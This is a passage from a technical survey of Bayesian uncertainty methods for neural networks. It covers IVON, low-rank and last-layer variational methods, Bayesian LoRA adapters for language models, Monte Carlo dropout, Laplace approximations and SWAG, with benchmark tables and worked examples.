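Training can fail if the starting curvature h₀ is too low. With h₀ = 0.001, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 86.7% at 0.01 and 92.7% at 0.5. Between 0.1 and 5, it changed by less than half a percentage point, but ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.039. The best value also depends on the network, since the GPT-2 models trained well at 0.001.

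Shen and colleagues mostly set the effective number of examples, λ, to the size of the training set, which gives the ordinary ELBO. When fine-tuning on very small data sets, however, they found that a larger λ could stabilise training and improve the results.

Setting λ far above the number of training examples also makes σ a tuned noise level, which no longer measures how uncertain the data leave each weight. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, set λ to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions. This counts each question roughly 1,200 times and, for the same curvature, makes σ about 35 times smaller. Calibration was still better than with AdamW (an ECE of 0.100 compared with 0.162), in a test where only small adapter layers had random weights. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give a billion as a common value of λ.

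Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's values by their mean and variance over the minibatch and keeps running averages of these statistics for prediction. A likely cause is that the statistics change with every weight sample, so the averages do not match any one set of weights. Shen and colleagues used a different kind of normalisation for ImageNet, but Osawa and colleagues had no trouble combining batch normalisation with VOGN.

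One workaround is to freeze the running averages, as Abdennadher and Garner (2026) did in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*. They trained speech classifiers whose units communicate by pulses. On a set of 35 spoken commands, IVON reached 79.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.013, compared with 77.0% and 0.022 for Adam. But IVON used minibatches of 32 without dropout, while Adam used minibatches of 128 with dropout, so some of the gain may come from those settings.

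IVON's curvature estimate divides by σ, which is often very small, so it is also sensitive to other noise in the gradient. This is a problem in differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to limit what the network reveals about any one example. *DP-IVON-GRADSQ* (Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes back to squaring the average gradient and subtracts the known variance of the privacy noise. This method was competitive with private forms of SGD and Adam under weak to moderate privacy but got worse under strong privacy.

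### The same Gaussians, fitted better

IVON still fits independent Gaussians, so the limits that Foong and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer also apply to it. Shen and colleagues show an example in which IVON's uncertainty grows between clusters of data, but we can learn little from one example about how often this happens.

An earlier version of IVON also won a 2021 competition to match the predictions of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors. The winning entry combined several separately trained Gaussians, so its success does not show that one Gaussian is enough. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) extends the same kind of update to distributions other than Gaussians. According to the paper, this should be similarly fast, but its comparison of different distributions uses a model with only one weight.

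## Making only part of the network random

Bayes by Backprop and IVON learn a separate spread for every weight. A network's predictions can also vary when only a small share of its parameters are random, which saves memory and makes the gradients less noisy. Researchers have built weight matrices from a few random factors, made only some layers random, and added small random matrices to otherwise fixed large language models.

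### Random scale factors for rows and columns

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, keep an ordinary weight matrix and multiply it by random factors:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ rᵢ sⱼ

Only r and s have distributions. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2,000 of these factors, each with a mean and a standard deviation. Including its one million weights, the layer stores 1,004,000 numbers, compared with two million for Bayes by Backprop. The weights are also correlated, because if rᵢ is 10% higher, all 1,000 weights leading into output i are 10% larger.

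The program multiplies the layer's inputs by s and its outputs by r instead of building the random matrix, so each example can have its own factors with little extra computation. This also works for convolutional and recurrent layers.

Because there are so few random numbers, a network can use a mixture of several Gaussians, each of which can fit a different peak of the posterior. Ten Gaussians add 0.4% to the parameters of a ResNet-50, compared with 900% for an ensemble of ten separate networks. This saves memory but not computation, because every training example still passes through the network once per Gaussian. Results improved up to eight Gaussians and got worse at 16, perhaps because memory was fixed and each minibatch therefore held fewer different examples.

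Dusenberry and colleagues used mixtures of four for their main tests. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network called Wide ResNet-28-10 gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.085 | 36.5 million |
| Mean-field Gaussians over all weights | 77.3% | 1.030 | 0.111 | 73 million |
| Four fixed sets of factors | 81.5% | 0.734 | 0.033 | 36.6 million |
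| Four Gaussians over the factors | 81.3% | 0.692 | 0.018 | 36.6 million |
| Four Cauchy distributions over the factors | 82.4% | 0.689 | 0.012 | 36.6 million |
| Ensemble of four narrower networks | 81.5% | 0.694 | 0.017 | 36.7 million |
| Ensemble of four full-size networks | 82.7% | 0.666 | 0.021 | 146 million |

About three-quarters of the improvement in NLL over the ordinary network comes from having four sets of factors, and the rest comes from the Gaussians around them. An ensemble of four narrower networks with the same total size does as well as the Gaussian version. A version with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values more often, does better, but its predictions averaged four samples per component instead of one.

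### Weight matrices made from two thin ones

Toure and Stephens replace the whole weight matrix by a product of two thin random matrices, W = ABᵀ, so that

wᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where k runs from 1 to the rank r. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 15, A and B have 15,000 entries each. A mean and a standard deviation for each entry make 60,000 parameters, 33 times fewer than Bayes by Backprop needs and 6% of what an ordinary layer stores.

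The entries of A and B are independent Gaussians, but weights in the same row or column are correlated because they share random entries. With a rank of 1, for example, the weights w₁₁ = a₁b₁ and w₁₂ = a₁b₂ both depend on a₁. If a₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and b₁ and b₂ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, each weight has a variance of 0.30 and their covariance is 0.25, so their correlation is 0.83. Weights that differ in both row and column share no random entries, so they are independent.

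The low rank also restricts the weights themselves, however, and not only their uncertainty. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces whose sizes are its singular values, d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …, and a matrix of rank r can reproduce only r of them. For a single linear layer, Toure and Stephens prove that keeping the largest r pieces changes the expected loss by at most

L R √(d²ᵣ₊₁ + d²ᵣ₊₂ + …)

where L limits how fast the loss can change and R limits the size of the input. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, keeping two pieces leaves out 1.1 of a total size of 11.2. In their transformer, the singular values fell especially quickly in the word embeddings, which hold 70% of the parameters.

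They compared the methods on predicting deaths in intensive care and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used newborns' records and news articles as the unfamiliar inputs.

| | Ordinary network | Mean-field | Low-rank | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: parameters | 22,400 | 44,800 | 13,600 | 112,000 |
| NLL | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Detecting newborns (AUROC) | – | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
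| Film reviews: parameters | 9.9 million | 19.8 million | 1.5 million | 49.6 million |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| NLL | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| Detecting news (AUROC) | – | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

On the film reviews, the low-rank network beat the mean-field one on every measure with a thirteenth of the parameters, and the ensemble beat both. On the hospital data, the low-rank network was best at detecting unfamiliar records, although its lead over the mean-field network was smaller than the variation between runs. But it had the worst NLL of the four. The rank-1 method had a better NLL than the low-rank network on both tasks but was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

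In a third test, on forecasting air pollution in Beijing, 79% of the true values fell inside the low-rank network's predicted ranges, compared with 31% for the ensemble. There is no such figure for the ordinary network, so the ranges probably reflect only the disagreement between sampled networks and leave out noise in the data. If so, an ensemble whose members agree would have narrow ranges that miss more of the true values. The ensemble had the lower forecasting error and was slightly better at recognising data from another city.

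Training on the film reviews took 8.2 minutes with the low-rank method, 23.1 with mean-field Gaussians and 64.7 with the ensemble. But in a controlled benchmark, a low-rank epoch was only 9% faster than a mean-field one, so most of the difference between their training times must come from other differences between the training runs. The low-rank method halved peak memory, from 721 to 358 MB.

### A random last layer

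Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, make only the output layer random. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features φ, and a regression network predicts

y = wᵀφ + noise

If w is Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix S, and the noise has variance v, then y is also Gaussian, with

mean = mᵀφ

variance = φᵀSφ + v

Computing both takes only one pass through the network. The first term of the variance is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. For two features with values 1 and 2, and weights with variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and a covariance of −0.01, the epistemic part is 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, whereas it would be 0.08 without the covariance.

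Training needs no random draws either. For one example, the average data loss over q is

(y − mᵀφ)²/(2v) + φᵀSφ/(2v) + ½ ln v + constant

which is the ordinary Gaussian loss plus a penalty on the uncertainty of the output. The KL term also has a formula. For classification, softmax rules out an exact result, so Harrison and colleagues optimise a lower bound on the ELBO and draw samples of the last layer to predict. The program computes the features only once. With 640 features and 100 classes, 20 samples take about 1.3 million multiplications instead of 20 passes through the whole network.

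Harrison and colleagues call the method "nearly computationally free", but that depends on the form of the covariance matrix S. A full covariance matrix for 640 features has about 205,000 distinct entries. With one matrix per class, 100 classes need about 20 million entries, more than half the number of parameters in the Wide ResNet. Storing only the variances would take 64,000 entries for all 100 classes.

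On CIFAR-100, training the network with a random last layer reduced ECE from 0.107 to 0.040, but NLL only from 0.941 to 0.913. An ensemble had a similar ECE of 0.041 and a much better NLL of 0.674. Bayes by Backprop did worse than all three, with an NLL of 1.611. Dusenberry and colleagues got an NLL of 1.030 with mean-field training of the same architecture, so much of the poor result is probably due to the training settings.

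The last layer did better at guiding exploration. In a bandit task where high rewards were very rare, its total regret was 24% of a random agent's, compared with 38% for the best of three earlier methods.

### What fixed features cannot express

The uncertainty of a random last layer depends on the input only through its features φ, so different inputs with the same features get the same prediction and the same uncertainty. If a network has learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, a photograph of a fox may produce the features of a dog, and the last layer will treat it as a dog. The model can't represent the possibility that it learned the wrong features. In the regression formula, the epistemic variance is even zero for an unfamiliar input that activates none of the features, unless the output has an uncertain bias.

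Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, that a random last layer can express uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the features. They instead make the last hidden layer random and the output layer fixed. They compute the exact distribution of each output using characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. The characteristic function of a sum of independent terms is the product of the terms' characteristic functions, and a formula gives the effect of a ReLU on a characteristic function. They do not need to assume that the output is Gaussian.

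One experiment compared a new output head with several others, all trained on frozen Wide ResNet features. On CIFAR-100, the new head had an expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.031, compared with 0.048 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.054 for a variational last layer and 0.056 for an ordinary head. The ordinary head had the best negative log-likelihood, and on CIFAR-10 the variational last layer was better calibrated than the new head.

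The exact calculation matters more for rare events. In a model of insurance claims, averaging over 1,000 weight samples underestimated the probability of a claim above €80,000 from an accident-prone driver by a factor of 100 million. Sampling agreed with the exact result only after 100 billion samples. But the new layer takes its inputs from deterministic features, so it does not represent uncertainty about them.

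### How much randomness a network needs

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that partly random networks are more than a lower-compute substitute for fully random ones. They prove that a network whose output has n dimensions needs only n random biases to approximate any continuous predictive distribution, provided the randomness enters before the last layer and a later layer is wide enough.

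The proof relies on the fact that a suitable function can turn Gaussian noise into draws from almost any distribution. For example, squaring a standard Gaussian number gives a skewed distribution with no negative values. A network that receives the input and a standard Gaussian number can learn the function needed. In regression, making only the last layer random is not enough, because Gaussian weights there always give a Gaussian output.

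The theorem is about what a network can represent with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. It also concerns the predictive distribution as a whole, which can be correct without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Bayes' rule calls for a posterior over every unknown weight, but Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody can compute that posterior well enough for this to justify making the whole network random. They re-examined the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of Izmailov and colleagues, which came from three separate chains. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for less than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Random resampling within one chain gave at least 94% agreement, so the chains had explored different parts of the posterior.

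They also applied mean-field training to different parts of a Wide ResNet-28-10 and averaged five weight samples:

| Random part | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All layers | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
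| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

Every partly random network did better than the fully random one, even though Sharma and colleagues did not tune the partly random networks and took tuned settings for the fully random and ordinary ones from earlier work. The network with a random input layer scored almost the same as the ordinary network, so it avoided the harm of mean-field training but had no measurable benefit. Only the network with a random last block clearly improved on the ordinary one, and only in NLL.

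### Uncertain adapters for language models

Companies and researchers often adapt a pretrained language model to a task by training it further on a small data set, which can make it overconfident. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

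*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to A and leaves B deterministic. If both were random, the noise in B would strongly change the model's outputs from the first step. B starts at zero, so noise in A has no effect until training changes B. With only A random, the adapter needs 98,304 numbers for this matrix. Each entry of A affects a whole column of W, so the full weights have correlated uncertainty.

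Applying plain Bayes by Backprop to A worked poorly, so Wang and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the softplus function with σ = g², which lets the standard deviations grow faster from small starting values, and used Flipout's random signs to reduce gradient noise.

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, use the IVON optimiser instead and make both A and B random. After training, they set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero. Blundell and colleagues had ranked weights by |μ|/σ, which also takes their size into account. Both papers tested six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, with these average results:

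| Model and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, ordinary LoRA | 77.7% | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| Llama2-7B, plain Bayes by Backprop, 10 samples | 75.6% | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama2-7B, BLoB, mean weights | 78.7% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Llama2-7B, BLoB, 10 samples | 77.6% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary LoRA | 79.5% | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.65 | 0.11 |
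| Llama-3.2-3B, BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.65 | 0.10 |

IVON is more accurate, but BLoB is better calibrated. With either method, predicting with only the mean weights gives a much lower ECE than ordinary LoRA. It also adds no computation to a prediction, because the program can merge the mean weights into W₀. Averaging ten samples improves calibration further but takes ten forward passes.

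Wang and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three ordinary adapters. Its average ECE was 0.19, no better than that of a single adapter. However, they averaged the adapters' raw scores instead of their probabilities, which tends to preserve overconfidence.

The calibration gains largely carried over to harder questions. Cong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on elementary science questions and tested it on five college subjects. ECE was 0.34 with ordinary LoRA and 0.12 with ten samples from either IVON or BLoB. Accuracy was 42.1% with ordinary LoRA, 41.8% with IVON and 39.6% with BLoB.

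IVON added little to the training time. On one consumer GPU, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds per step, while sampling the weights took 1.0 millisecond and the optimiser's update took 0.5 milliseconds.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Cong and colleagues tested written solutions to school mathematics problems by having Qwen-2.5-3B produce 32 answers per problem and taking a majority vote. Accuracy was 66.9% with ordinary LoRA, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% when the answers came from four weight samples. There was no clear gain on a Python programming benchmark.

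An existing adapter can also be made random without further training. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) search for the largest amount of Gaussian noise they can add to the weights while keeping the model's performance acceptable. They prove that, under mild conditions, this search is equivalent to a form of variational training. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. But their Gaussian is equally wide in every direction it covers, so it cannot reflect that the data determine some directions better than others.

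Work on such adapters continued with *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which aims at better calibration in fields such as medical diagnosis, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026). Any method that keeps W₀ fixed has the same limitation as a random last layer. It can represent uncertainty about what the model learned from the new data, but not about what it learned in pretraining.

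## Dropout, Laplace and weight averaging: uncertainty from an ordinary training run

Variational training includes the weight distribution in the loss, even when only a few layers or adapters have random weights. Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging with a Gaussian) keep the ordinary loss and derive a distribution over weights from the trained network. In the table, M is the number of weights, S the number of weight samples per prediction and K the number of stored snapshots.

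| | Monte Carlo dropout | Laplace, last layer only | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Random units switched off | Gaussian as wide as the curvature of the loss allows | Gaussian fitted to weights visited during training |
| Extra training | None if the network already uses dropout | One pass through the training data | Further epochs at a constant learning rate |
| Stored numbers | M | M plus two small matrices | About (K + 2) × M |
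| Passes per prediction | S | 1 | S |

### Leaving dropout on

Programs normally turn dropout off to make predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. For a new input, switch off each unit with the same probability as in training.
3. Run a forward pass with the remaining units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty.

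Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit stays on with probability p, an outgoing weight with trained value m has mean pm and variance p(1 − p)m². With m = 0.5 and a dropout rate of 20%, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The trained value and the dropout rate determine the standard deviation, so there is no need to learn a second number for each weight. A unit's outgoing weights are perfectly correlated because they all become zero together.

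Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training approximately maximises an ELBO with this distribution as q. The random mask for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of the expected log-likelihood, and the KL term is approximately weight decay. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions that a network with random weights can approximate.

They tried the method on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the last measurement, a ReLU network with dropout turned off confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout on, the prediction was no better, but its spread was wide. A tanh network had a much smaller spread, and their plot shows eight standard deviations for it, compared with two for the ReLU network. The choice of activation function therefore strongly affects the uncertainty.

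The main drawback is the need for repeated passes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that hardware with limited resources may not be able to run them at the same time.

### A spread that need not shrink with more data

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out what dropout does in a very simple network. Its output is a sum of H weights, each dropped with probability r, and it learns to predict a single number. If the training data have the average ȳ, squared-error training leads to

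w = ȳ / (H(1 − r) + r)

variance of the output = H r(1 − r) ȳ² / (H(1 − r) + r)²

The formula for the variance includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such a network with 500 weights and a dropout rate of 20% on 3,200 numbers with an average of 10. The formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. The true variance of an average of 3,200 such numbers is 0.0003 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. The variance from dropout was therefore nearly 200 times too high in the first case and about 2.4 times too high in the second.

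The variance also grows with ȳ². Recording temperatures in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius would change an average of 10 to 283 and multiply the variance by 800. When a larger network with a bias in its last layer was trained on a noisy but constant function, its weights went to zero and the bias held the constant, so the variance vanished. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers, because the non-linear layers that follow make the variance depend less on the size of the output.

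Defenders reply that the dropout rate is a parameter of q and needs fitting like any other. In the example, a rate of about 0.16% would give the correct variance for the first data set and 13.5% for the second, and both rates would fall with more data. Practitioners usually choose the rate by trying several values, and methods such as Concrete Dropout (2017) learn it during training.

The reply helps only if people choose the dropout rate for its effect on uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used 12.5% because accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, but the most accurate rate may not give the right spread. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* found that mutual information estimates from dropout fell within a narrow range. Such estimates may be good enough for ranking inputs in active learning,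 but not for uses that depend on the actual values.

Even a well-chosen dropout rate sets only the overall level of uncertainty, and the spread can still be wrong for particular inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted models to points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network sampled with a Markov chain became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout gave about the same spread everywhere, whether there were 15, 50 or 150 training points. In a two-dimensional test, its variance stayed flat across a hole in the data where its errors were large.

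Changing the random starting weights changed the dropout network's predictions, but its variance stayed flat. Combining networks with different starting weights produced more uncertainty in the gap, because they disagreed most there. The tests used small networks with a fixed dropout rate of 15%, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

A more basic objection is that q puts all its probability on a finite set of networks, since H units allow at most 2^H possible masks. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) found that on problems with a known solution, the predictive distribution gave the true model zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani had described q as highly multimodal, but Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the many peaks in its predictions come from the design of dropout, not from the true predictive distribution.

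### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained with weight decay. Its weights w* are at a minimum of the loss L(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w), where the slope is zero. Close to the minimum, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ Λ (w − w*)

where Λ is the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), which makes it approximately a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Λ⁻¹. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, Λ is the curvature of the data loss plus 1/s² on the diagonal.

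Consider a classifier with one weight, which gives the positive class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and suppose it has seen one positive example. With s = 1, the loss is −ln p + w²/2. Its slope, −(1 − p) + w, is zero at w = 0.401, where p = 0.599. The curvature is p(1 − p) + 1 = 1.240, so the variance is 0.806. The table compares this with the exact posterior, and repeats the comparison for a prior ten times as wide:

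| Prior and method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that w is negative | Evidence p(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, Laplace | 0.40 | 0.90 | 33% | 0.496 |
| s = 1, exact | 0.41 | 0.91 | 32% | 0.500 |
| s = 10, Laplace | 3.36 | 4.85 | 24% | 0.443 |
| s = 10, exact | 7.85 | 6.19 | 5% | 0.500 |

The Laplace approximation is excellent with the narrow prior, but with the wide one it gives far too much probability to negative weights. The posterior under the wide prior is lopsided, because large positive weights all fit the example well and negative ones fit it badly. Laplace fits a symmetrical Gaussian using only the curvature at the peak, so it misses this asymmetry. Variational training avoids part of the error by averaging the curvature over the approximate posterior q.

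The last column comes from a formula that Laplace provides for the evidence:

log p(D) ≈ −L(w*) + (M/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det Λ

Practitioners can use the Laplace approximation to choose the width of the prior without validation data, either after training or repeatedly during it. Tuning the width on validation data is also common, but *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* found that this tends to leave the network overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

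### Shrinking the matrix

For a network with a million weights, the matrix Λ has 10¹² entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take 4 terabytes, and inverting the matrix would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

The diagonal version of the Laplace approximation keeps only the curvature of the loss along each weight, so it stores one extra number per weight and inverts each separately. Like the mean-field methods, it ignores correlations and makes correlated weights look too certain.

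The Kronecker-factored version (KFAC) keeps approximate correlations within each layer and ignores those between layers. For the weights from input i to output j and from input k to output l, it estimates the shared curvature as

Aᵢₖ Gⱼₗ

A contains the average product of each pair of inputs to the layer, and G contains the average product of each pair of gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, A and G have a million entries each, while the full matrix for that layer has a trillion. The factorisation assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients.

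A common shortcut for adding the prior is to add 1/s to the diagonal of each factor. If A, G and s are all 1, the precision should be 1 × 1 + 1 = 2, but the shortcut gives (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4 and so halves the variance. Decomposing both factors into eigenvectors avoids this error.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, compared the versions on a small classifier of clothing pictures, averaging over 100 weight samples:

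| Matrix | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 0.302 | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker-factored | 89.9% | 0.282 | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full | 89.8% | 0.285 | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

KFAC matched the full matrix on familiar images in half the prediction time, but it was hardly better than the diagonal version at recognising unfamiliar ones. The correlations it leaves out therefore seem to matter for that task.

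The last-layer version treats only the output weights as random. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer versions the most practical, and Daxberger and colleagues make a last-layer KFAC approximation the default in their software. For a Wide ResNet, it increased memory from 11 to 12 MB. When they applied it to an already trained network, it usually predicted better than a Laplace approximation over all weights, which tended to underfit. Like any random last layer, it leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers have learned. A compromise makes only a small subnetwork random, using the weights with the largest estimated variances and storing their full matrix.

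### Gauss-Newton curvature and linearised predictions

The exact curvature can be negative in some directions, but a Gaussian cannot have a negative variance. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) reports curvature values from −272 to 3,580 for a trained image classifier, so training had not reached a true minimum.

For each training example, the curvature of the data loss has two parts. One depends on how the loss bends as the outputs change, the other on how the outputs themselves bend as the weights change. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first part:

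G = Σ JᵀCJ

Here J contains the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and C contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and computing it does not require second derivatives of the network.

Leaving out the second part amounts to replacing the network by a straight-line approximation around w*:

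f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(w − w*)

The resulting Gaussian fits this linearised model. Drawing weights from it and putting them into the original network can therefore give poor predictions, even on the training data. Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂, training has set both weights to 1, and a very precise observation requires an output of 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is zero and only the prior limits the spread. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the samples are roughly

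w₁ = 1 + a/√2 and w₂ = 1 − a/√2

with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. Their product is 1 − a²/2, which averages 0.5 instead of 1. The linearised model gives 1 for every sample.

Linearised prediction also removes the need for sampling in regression, because the output is Gaussian with variance JΛ⁻¹Jᵀ plus the noise. For a classifier with two classes, a score with mean μ and variance v gives a probability of approximately

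1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πv/8)))

A score of 2 gives 88% confidence if v is 0 and 78% if v is 4. Computing J for all the weights takes a backward pass for each output of each new input, which is slow with many classes. For the last layer, J consists of the features the forward pass has already computed, and the linear approximation is exact.

### Laplace for language-model adapters

The Laplace approximation suits LoRA adapters because they have few weights and their training needs no changes. The rank-8 adapter in the earlier example, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, has 65,536 weights, so a full curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Kronecker factoring reduces this to about 33.6 million, nearly all in two 4,096 by 4,096 factors, which is still 500 times the size of the adapter. Keeping only the ten strongest eigenvectors of each large factor would leave about 82,000 numbers.

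An adapter's correction is the product BA, so multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by the same constant leaves the correction unchanged. The curvature is zero in that direction, as in the example with two weights, and sampling A and B separately can damage the fit. Linearised prediction avoids the problem but requires derivatives for every possible answer, which is manageable for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

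### When the likelihood is wrong

Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ribbon* that curvature gives the right uncertainty only if the model describes the data correctly. Suppose we estimate an average from 100 numbers, using a model with a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Laplace calculates the curvature from the assumed variance, so it gives the average a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.04.

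The "sandwich" covariance, H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N, corrects this. H is the average curvature per example, and F is the average of the squared gradients, or of their outer products if there are several weights. In the example, H is 1 and F is 4, which gives the correct 0.04. Ribbon gets this covariance by estimating how the trained weights would move if the training examples had slightly different random importance, without retraining the network. Its theory covers well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters, so the evidence that it works for neural networks is experimental.

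### Uncertainty from the network's own predictions

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the distribution over weights and approximate the predictive distribution directly. Their method, SSLA, works for regression:

1. Train the network and predict y for a new input.
2. Add this prediction to the training data as if someone had observed it.
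3. Train again and record how the fit changes.

The log-probability of the prediction is then approximately

change in log-likelihood + change in log-prior − ½ × change in ln det Λ

Retraining a large network for every prediction takes too much computation. ASSLA, a version that needs less, keeps the original weights and updates only the curvature.

The earlier one-weight regression model, which had a single observation of y = 2, shows the effect of skipping retraining. Its exact prediction for a new observation is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1.5. At y = 1, retraining would leave the weight at 1, and the curvature rises from 2 to 3, so the log-density is the exact −1.12 with or without retraining. At y = 3, retraining moves the weight to 1.67 and gives the exact log-density of −2.46. ASSLA keeps the weight at 1 and gives −3.12, so it makes values far from the predicted mean look too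 unlikely.

Rodemann and colleagues saw the same weakness in a neural network trained on a wavy curve with varying noise, where ASSLA's wider, high-confidence intervals contained too few of the true values. Standard Laplace intervals were too wide, and SSLA's calibration was unstable and depended on the form of the curvature matrix. Rodemann and colleagues report better calibration than standard Laplace across many regression tasks, but ASSLA is a risky choice when high-confidence intervals matter most.

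### SWAG: a Gaussian from the path of training

SWAG uses the fact that SGD keeps moving if the learning rate stays high. The method of Maddox and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start from a trained network and continue SGD at a constant, fairly high learning rate.
2. After each epoch, update the running averages of every weight and of its square.
3. Store how far the current weights are from their running average, and keep the last K of these deviations as the columns of a matrix D.
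4. At the end, form a Gaussian centred on the average weights w̄ with covariance

   ½ [ diag(average of w² − w̄²) + DDᵀ/(K − 1) ]

The first term gives each weight its own variance, and the second captures how weights moved together. The factor of ½ is there because each term already includes the full variance. To draw a sample, the program computes

w = w̄ + σ z₁/√2 + D z₂/√(2(K − 1))

where σ contains the standard deviations from the first term, z₁ has one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ has only K.

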